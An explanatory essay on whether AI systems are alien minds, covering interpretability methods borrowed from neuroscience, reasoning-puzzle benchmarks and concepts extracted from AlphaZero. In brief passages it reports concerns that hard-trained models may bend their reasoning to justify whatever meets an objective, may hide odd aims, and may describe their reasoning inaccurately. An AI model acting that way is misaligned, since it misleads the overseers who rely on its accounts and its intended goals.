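# Are AI systems alien minds, and can brain science read them?

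## What "alien intelligence" means and what brain science can measure

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "alien intelligence" to mean a mind whose abilities, goals or concepts differ in kind from human ones, and not only in speed. Most of the current debate is about language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These are neural networks that companies train to predict text and then train further to act as assistants. Because anyone can talk with them in plain English, it is natural to assume that they are something like a person. Some researchers think this assumption is dangerously wrong. Others think it is roughly right, since the systems learned from human writing, and still others deny that the systems have minds of any kind.

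Conversation alone will not settle whether an AI system has a person-like mind, because a good enough imitation would produce the same words. So researchers also study what goes on inside a trained network and how this produces behaviour, a field called interpretability. It takes many of its methods from neuroscientists, who have spent decades inferring what a brain is doing from partial and indirect measurements.

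### A faster human, or a different kind of mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several ways a machine might outthink people. A speed superintelligence could do what a human does, but faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his figures: electronic components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. But it would otherwise be a human mind, and someone who could slow its thoughts down could follow each step. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it were no better or faster at the tasks people already do. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, which extra time would not close. He also thought each form could eventually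 lead to the others, so a mind that was only faster than ours might produce one that was strange to us.

The idea of a quality superintelligence still ranks minds, placing it above people. An older idea, that minds might differ without being ranked, usually goes by the phrase "the space of possible minds", which comes from a 1984 paper by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and everything that engineers might build. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, turned the phrase into a warning. He argued that people share one brain design and so occupy a tiny dot in this space, while "artificial intelligence" covers nearly all the rest, so we learn almost nothing from the label about how a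 given machine will behave. The warning is sound as far as it goes, but we can't infer from the size of the space where in it AI systems will fall, because engineers do not pick minds at random.

*Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015) turned the idea into an optimistic forecast. Kevin Kelly, a writer at *Wired* magazine, argued that human thinking is "only one species of thinking" and that the most valuable machines would be those that think what people cannot. They would not need to think faster or more deeply than people, and some would think more simply. His examples were chess programs, self-driving cars and a system that could pick one face out of some three billion. None of these learned mainly from human writing, but the systems that later came to dominate the field did, which affects how much weight his forecast deserves today.

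The most prominent recent statement of this view is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed" because it results from repeating one simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. The resulting system works through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour, but no description that people can fully understand captures its overall behaviour. Pachocki concludes that such an intelligence is not directly comparable to a human one, so it could become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything. He also concludes that we cannot assume it holds human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. These points support caution more than they prove that AI differs from human minds. Different processes can produce similar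 results, as when bats and birds evolved wings separately, and experiments are needed to test whether training has produced something similar to human thinking.

### Four senses of "alien"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "alien" in different senses. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes four.

A system may be alien in its ability profile, meaning that it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Pierucci and colleagues interpret Pachocki in this sense. It is the easiest sense to satisfy, since even a pocket calculator has an inhuman profile, and nobody finds calculators mysterious. People can still recognise each ability when the combination is unfamiliar.

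A system may be alien in its goals, pursuing ends its makers didn't intend. On one account, training picks out a single human-like character, the assistant, from the many a network can enact. On a rival hypothesis, the network beneath the character has agency of its own, and its aims could be very odd. Odd aims can still be easy to state. Pachocki worries, for instance, that a model trained hard enough on difficult objectives will learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the objective, a failing people know well in themselves.

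Another sense of "alien" covers ideas that humans were unlikely to reach. Pierucci and colleagues take this sense from work by Artiles and others on an "alien space of science", meaning coherent research directions that existing research communities would probably never have proposed. Such an idea is alien only because it was unlikely. Once somebody writes it down, scientists can test it and teach it like any other hypothesis. A proof that a machine finds and mathematicians can then read belongs in this category too, however startling it is.

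In the strongest sense, a model would be alien if it represented and used a distinction that humans cannot adequately conceptualize. A distinction that people merely lack a word for would not qualify. Russian requires speakers to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, and although English has one word for both, English speakers can see and learn the difference. Pierucci and colleagues offer a formal argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions people could ever write, but they leave open the empirical question of whether trained models use any that are inaccessible to humans.

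Evidence that a system is alien in one sense does not show that it is alien in another. We can infer little about a system's goals from superhuman results in mathematics, and a system with ordinary concepts might have appalling goals.

### Human-like, or not a mind at all

Two positions oppose the alien view, but they also conflict with each other. According to the first, language models are like humans in important ways because they learned from human writing. Predicting what a person will write next is easier with a representation of what that person believes, wants and feels, so a network trained on vast amounts of human writing should end up with something like a working human psychology. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) surveys the evidence and finds "striking similarities to human cognition" alongside real differences.

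Their review discusses false-belief tasks, which psychologists devised for children. In these tests, a character holds a mistaken belief and the child must predict what the character will do. One study used forty newly written tasks, to rule out memorised answers, and found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another researcher altered the standard story, in which a bag of popcorn has "chocolate" on the label. He made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but the older GPT-3.5 still predicted the false belief. Later work found that many such errors, which look like rote imitation, arose because the models had learned about the world from text alone and failed to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors went away. The models' reasoning about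 belief was therefore more human-like than the errors suggested, though they lacked ordinary knowledge that any sighted child would have.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the inference that an AI trained on human text will have a human-like mind. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* (2025), they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar without getting drunk herself. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, since she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so any process that rewarded accuracy would train the drunkenness out of her. People do predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place, but only because they share a brain design and can use their own as a template, and a network has no such template.

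The actress analogy is a good argument against a careless version of the human-like view, but a weaker one against a careful version. An actress has a mind of her own before she studies anyone, whereas a network starts as random numbers and acquires whatever mind it has by learning to predict people. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk. If a network has similar parts, and companies then train it to play one character nearly all the time, it is not obvious what different mind would remain behind the performance. They answer that anyone who expects the inner actress to come to resemble her role needs a further argument. That seems right, and evidence from inside the models should bear on the question.

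The other opposing position rejects the premise, shared by both of these, that large models are agents in the making. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and their colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that other people have gathered. A price compresses a vast amount of knowledge about who needs what into one number, and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly compresses the written record, and can also rearrange what it has compressed. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. On their account, we mistake the chatbot for a someone because stories have always used invented characters, such as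 Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to carry information, and the chatbot is a successor to those characters.

Farrell and colleagues think large models lack the capacities of humans and other animals to perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and devise new goals. They say large models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. They grant that an artificial system could in principle have these capacities one day, and brains are physical systems that already have them. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, where they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

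Part of this argument is out of date. Pachocki describes models that operate computers, collaborate with people and one another, and carry out research projects, all of which are hard to do without acting on a changing world and adjusting to the results. The point about where the models' knowledge came from still holds, but it may not rule out a mind, since people also get most of what they know from others. Keller and Eisenmann reply more generally to arguments from simple training that a simple objective need not produce simple machinery. Evolution's objective is little more than survival and reproduction, yet it produced territorial defence and friendship.

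Whether a machine feels anything is a separate question from all of these. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that psychologists distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. They add that crediting a system with one does not automatically credit it with the other.

### From text to activations to the next word

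A language model receives text as a series of numbers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own, and replaces each token with a number. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The network then swaps each number for a vector, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted to represent something like the token's possible meanings.

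These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, and if "baseball" came earlier, attention can strip the animal out. Next, each vector goes through a bank of artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. In the plainest version that function turns negative totals into zero:

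activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The neuron's output is its activation, and the same word serves for the whole list of such outputs at one layer. After the last layer the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, so that token i gets

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

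The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of repetitions.

Training sets the network's weights, and nobody decides at any stage what a given neuron is for. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with billions or even trillions of random values and have the network predict the next word in snippets of real text. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Companies then train the network further, using examples of instructions followed well and human ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant.

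Most neurons do not have a single function. Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, such as "activates for military related words". The explanations closely matched the real activity of more than a thousand neurons, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

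The leading explanation is superposition: a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns. (A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something, such as a place, a feeling or a digit.) A toy case shows how. Take two neurons and three features, and assign the features three directions spaced evenly around a circle, at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). To read off how strongly a feature is present, multiply the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, add the products and treat a negative result as zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. Nothing has gone wrong, although three features share two neurons. If the first two are present together, each reads ½, and the network has lost some accuracy. So the scheme pays when features seldom occur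 together, and most things in the world are absent from most sentences. The price falls on whoever studies the neurons. The first neuron in this example changes its output for all three features, and looking at it alone would suggest a muddle. (These toy neurons may output negative numbers, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

### What scanners and electrodes record

Brain activity is harder to observe. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly by tracking blood oxygen, which changes because active tissue draws a richer supply of blood. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records one number for each. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a typical voxel is a cube three millimetres on a side, and its number reflects the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half of those neurons fell silent while the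 other half became more active, the number might barely change.

The signal also lags, because blood flow peaks roughly five seconds after the activity that prompted it and takes even longer to settle. Someone reading four words a second has read another twenty words by then, so the responses to the words in a sentence overlap and researchers have to separate them statistically. But fMRI can cover the whole living brain without surgery.

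Electrodes, by contrast, record fine detail from a small part of the brain. A fine wire can pick up the electrical pulses of a single neuron, timed to about a millisecond, but it detects only the neurons right around it. In people, doctors place these wires for medical reasons, most often to find the source of epileptic seizures, so where researchers can record depends on the patient's illness. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, report that the densest modern probes record from thousands of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so even recording from ten thousand would capture only one in every 8.6 million.

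Even this sparse sampling produced one of the best-known findings in neuroscience. In the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is important for memory, researchers found "concept cells", single neurons that respond selectively to one landmark or person. Some responded to the Sydney Opera House and others to the actress Jennifer Aniston, whose name is now associated with the discovery.

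The brain probably does not keep one cell for each thing it knows. If only one neuron among billions stood for Aniston, a few wires in a few patients would almost certainly have missed it, so many neurons must respond to her. Experimenters also cannot show a patient every person and place, so a cell that responds to one picture out of a hundred might respond to dozens of other things that nobody tried.

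Serre and Pavlick compare these cells to a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" found in a language model, which is active when the text is about the bridge. The two are similar, but researchers could examine the model far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a patient's brain. The model's feature is a pattern across many neurons, which they could find because they had the activations of all of them. They could also run as much text as they liked through the model to see what else activated the pattern.

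### Reading, changing and rerunning a network

Quanta Magazine compares the data available from a language model to a perfect map of a person's brain together with an electrode on every neuron. Researchers can record each activation as the model processes a sentence, change any of them to see how the output is affected, or copy activations from one run into another. They can also repeat an experiment from the same starting point, since a network with fixed weights does not change between runs, while a brain never returns to its earlier state. Any difference between two otherwise identical runs therefore comes from the one thing the experimenter altered.

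This work often uses three tools, each with a counterpart in brain science. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that told true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, using a middle layer of the small model Llama-3-8B. This result casts some doubt on the claim that such models have no conception of truth. Neuroscientists use essentially the same method to decode what a person is seeing from patterns across voxels.

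A probe shows that information can be read from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they add a pattern to the activations or remove one and see how behaviour changes. In an example from Serre and Pavlick, a model receives the word "good". Adding one pattern makes it answer "bad", and adding another makes it answer "bueno".

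A lesion is damage to part of a brain, or the switching off of part of a network. Researchers use lesions to infer what the part did. Neurologists have to rely largely on strokes and injuries they can't control, while interpretability researchers can switch off any component precisely and reversibly. The inference can still mislead, because a vital function can look unnecessary when other components also perform it or take it over. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which other components changed their behaviour to do the work of the part that researchers had turned off, and others in which many separate clusters were doing exactly the same thing.

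So complete access has not brought complete understanding. A distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982 helps explain why. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system has to cover three levels: what the system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds up prices. It may do this by adding digits from the right and carrying, using either gears or transistors. Knowing everything about the transistors would not by itself reveal that the machine was adding.

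Keller and Eisenmann point out that people know the hardware that runs language models down to the logic gates. People also have the software that multiplies the matrices, and they chose the training objective. They don't know the procedure that training produced, the steps by which a particular set of weights gets from a question to an answer. "Alien" can apply only at the level of that procedure. A person and a machine may give the same answer to every question on a test but reach those answers by procedures that have nothing in common.

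## Puzzles that machines and people solve in different ways

To test whether people and machines reach the same answer in different ways, researchers can ask for the rule as well as the answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues did this with a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy.

The puzzles are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to draw only on what people grasp early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes, so that the test would compare people and machines fairly. Machines did badly at it for years. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning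 model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers), got 88 per cent on a set of 100 puzzles. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A high score does not show whether o3 had the ideas that Chollet wanted to test. To find out, Beger, Yi and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). Mitchell and two co-authors had introduced ConceptARC in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Early language models did poorly on these puzzles, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 still did much worse than people.

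Beger and colleagues tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave each puzzle either as a picture or as a table of digits in which each digit stood for a colour (0 for black, 1 for blue and so on). The model had to return the finished grid and a rule in plain English. The team compared these with the grids and rules of people who had done the same puzzles as pictures for the 2023 study.

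The team then judged every rule by hand. Some rules captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, some fitted the examples through an unrelated pattern, and some didn't fit them at all. The last column below combines the second and third groups. The models in this comparison could also write and run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids, from digits (%) | Correct grids, from pictures (%) | Correct answers whose rule missed the intended idea (%) |
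|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 18.6 |
| People | not tested | 73 | 7.3 |

(The models' figures in the last column are for digits.) When given digits, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, and it did a little better without Python, at 77 per cent. But more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that missed the point of the puzzle. The equivalent figure for people is uncertain, because for about 19 per cent of their correct answers the rule was missing or too unclear to judge. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 9 per cent.

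In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells, and the solver has to return the colour in the middle. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input," and o3 gave essentially the same rule. Claude's rule was strange, but it fitted all the examples and gave the correct output. It was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by code number and return the one with the second smallest number, or the only one if there was just one.

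For example, the model would receive a made-up row of red, grey and cyan as 2, 5, 8. Each colour appears once, so all three tie for rarest. The second smallest number is 5, which is grey, and grey is also in the middle. If the row were instead grey, red and cyan, or 5, 2, 8, a person would answer red, but Claude's rule would still give grey because sorting the numbers discards their positions.

Some of the unintended rules were less arbitrary. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a magenta cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a low-level substitute for the idea of containment, but it is close to how a mathematician would define "outside". So the count of missed ideas depends partly on how one thinks a person should express them.

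It also depends on whether the stated rules describe what the models did. The rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked, but a model could still work out an answer one way and describe another. Claude does something like this when it explains how it adds two numbers, as a later section describes. The models were also inconsistent. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of them.

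My main reservation, which Beger and colleagues also raise, is about what each solver saw. People looked at pictures, which have no code numbers to sort, and nobody has tested what people would do with tables of digits. Someone who saw only 5, 2, 8 might well try sorting too. When o3 worked from pictures, 30 per cent of its correct answers also had rules that missed the intended idea, but this does not settle the question because o3 could use Python to turn a picture back into numbers.

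Accuracy can also understate what a model has grasped. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of them but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent. It often understood the rule but misread the size of the grid or put something in the wrong place.

### Testing machines like babies and animals

Mitchell drew a general lesson from this work in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and published the argument as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. AI researchers often give a model a test made for people and report the score, but such tests assume a human test-taker. A law or medical exam is some evidence of a person's general ability partly because no person can memorise a large share of everything written on the subject. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't make such assumptions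 or ask their subjects to explain themselves. They have learned to look for a simpler explanation of any impressive result and to design an experiment that would test for it.

The best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who appeared to do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composer of a piece of music by tapping his hoof. People suspected a trick, but Hans could perform without his trainer, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for a slight change in the questioner's expression and stopping when he saw it. Questioners made this change without meaning to, and Pfungst could not suppress it even when he tried.

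Disputes over what an experiment shows rarely end neatly. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. Nearly all the infants later reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the infants preferred the square, and when it bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly between the two shapes. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had obscured what the circle was trying to do. Later, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants, and in 2024 they reported no significant preference for the helper.

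Mitchell complains that this kind of argument by experiment is rare in AI. If a model treats the digits in an ARC puzzle only as labels for colours, other labels should work just as well. To test this, Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the original ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. It had scored 77 and 81 per cent in two runs with digits, and it scored 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. Some of its success therefore came from familiarity with the digits. But GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score, whereas Hans could not answer at all without a face to read, so a shortcut explains only part of what the model can do.

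Another control is to write new puzzles and test each rule more thoroughly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle. They tested only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best model got 63 per cent of the grids right but solved all ten grids for less than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten for only about 1 per cent of the puzzles (0.63 to the power of ten). The model had evidently found a dependable rule for a fair number of puzzles and something less dependable for the rest.

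### Questions that people find easy

The systems in Mitchell's main study are old for the field. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested much newer ones in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for people but that had each been answered wrongly by at least one model. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

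The top five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. These five averaged 86 per cent on this measure. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19 per cent.

The calculation starts from six tries at each question. If c of the six were correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

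C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model that was right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83 per cent, but its consistency score is 5/15, or 33 per cent. Multiplying the scores of the four variants gives the score for the family.

Much of the drop from single-try to consistent accuracy follows from the arithmetic of repeated tries, and would affect people too. Four people tried one question from each family, without calculators or other tools, and got 91 per cent right, which is below the single-try scores of the top five models. Nobody measured how people would do over sixteen tries. The drop is a good reason to check a model's work, but it doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than a person.

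The kinds of mistake are better evidence of a difference. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. More thinking time barely helped with the visual questions. It raised one Google model's consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

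The selection of questions may exaggerate the contrast. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and by 2026 it probably took a trickier question to make a model fail in text than in pictures. The text questions would then have been harder for people too. Even so, models would still differ from people if they failed simple questions about pictures but not simple questions in text.

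### Where people and machines go wrong together

People make some of the models' other mistakes too. In 8 per cent of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the well-known version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. When people were asked about an event that never happened, three out of four also accepted the premise and named a real treaty. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* that both people and language models are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because roses are flowers.

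Images altered to fool neural networks can also mislead people who see them briefly, though such images once looked like strong evidence that machines see in an alien way. Researchers can take a photograph of a vase that a network labels correctly and change the pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, but the network confidently labels it a cat. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google showed people such images for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations pushed them towards the same wrong answers as the networks. To test whether the alterations simply made the pictures harder to see, the team also turned each pattern upside down before adding it, and people then made fewer mistakes.

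A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people longer to look at two altered copies of one photograph, of a vase for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat more often than chance, even when the changes were tiny. The effect is small, and people don't mistake the vase for a cat the way the network does. But they are sensitive to some of the same patterns, and the team's tests suggested that this sensitivity came more from the statistics of natural images than from the design of the networks.

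*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject, with the help of Claude models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples, or 21 per cent, among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. If machines succeeded in mathematics by searching through huge numbers of cases, we would expect counterexamples to dominate their results, because a single case can refute a general claim, but no number of cases can prove one.

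This is evidence against the view that AI merely searches, but it is weaker evidence that machines think like mathematicians. A true conjecture has no counterexample, so the mix of results depends partly on which conjectures are false. Two mathematicians could also prove the same theorem in very different ways. To learn whether the machines' proofs resemble human ones, someone would have to compare the arguments.

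### What different errors can show

A system that makes unfamiliar mistakes may lack some training, reach its answers by a different route, or have a different kind of mind. Accuracy scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

If a gap in training causes the errors, more training of the right sort should fix them, and the improvement should carry over to questions unlike those in the training. The visual errors seem to come largely from such a gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a consistency score of 31 per cent on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62 per cent. A deep difference between minds would probably not shrink that much from one version to the next. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers may have trained their models on very similar pictures.

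If a machine solves a puzzle differently from a person, there should be evidence of this even when their answers agree. Researchers can look for it with puzzles on which two rules give different results, such as the row 5, 2, 8, and they should give people and machines the same digits or the same pictures. They can also look inside the network. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles with similar internal activations tended to share an operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles belonged to different concepts. A person might sort the puzzles differently, but moving and removing objects are familiar ideas to people. Steering could test whether a model relies on grouping puzzles by operation.

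Evidence for a different kind of mind would have to be stronger. The difference would have to persist when people and machines had the same inputs and comparable practice, and appear across many unrelated tasks. In the strongest of the four senses of "alien", the system would also have to use a distinction that people could not learn. Claude's rule for finding the middle colour is peculiar, but it is far from alien in this sense, because anyone who reads it can follow it and work out when it will fail.

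## Chess ideas learned from a machine, and concepts humans may lack

Claude stated its odd rule for the middle colour in plain English. Learning from AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is harder because nobody has put its ideas into words. It outplays everyone at a game people have studied for centuries, and it learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

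### A concept as a direction in the activations

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses the network to play out many possible continuations and selects the one that leads to the best position. This leaves a record of selected and rejected lines, which Schut and colleagues used to look for concepts without specifying them in advance.

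Suppose AlphaZero prefers one plan to another because it leads to more of some quality, such as active pieces. Some pattern in the activations should then be stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected one. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the rejected line. The team looked for a list of weights v, one for each neuron in a layer, such that

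v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Many lists will pass this test. Out of these the team chose the one with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero. (A list of nothing but zeros passes trivially, so the method has to rule it out, for instance by requiring the preferred line to win by some margin.) The result is a direction in the activations, and each such direction was a candidate concept.

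In a layer with two neurons, the activations might be (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 3) along the rejected one. The weights (1, 1) give scores of 4 and 6 against 2 and 4, so they pass because the preferred line scores higher at each step. The weights (1, 0) also pass, with 3 and 4 against 1 and 1, and they are simpler because they ignore the second neuron. The layer that supplied many of the real candidates has 16,384 numbers, so many directions would fit a single pair of lines by accident. To reduce noise, the team compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

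### Choosing ideas that were new and teachable

The team began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Ideas that distinguish the two versions probably emerged late in training, after the program had mastered the basics.

Next, they tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

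The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each candidate concept from each set of directions, and kept it only if the machine's directions rebuilt it better than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every thousand would have survived both filters.

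There was some reason to expect AlphaZero to have chess ideas that were new to humans. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, its games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games spanned 7,857, although the board positions were about equally varied. But the comparison measures what grandmasters play, and they may avoid an idea they know because they think it is bad. A direction missing from their games is therefore at least as much a sign that they judge ideas differently as that they can't conceive of them.

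### Four grandmasters before and after

The four players had all held world titles. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

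In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, so that Black would chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then went back to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. White stands better after this sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

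| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16, not the 7 out of 15 they print.) The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, worse on 2 and the same on 3.

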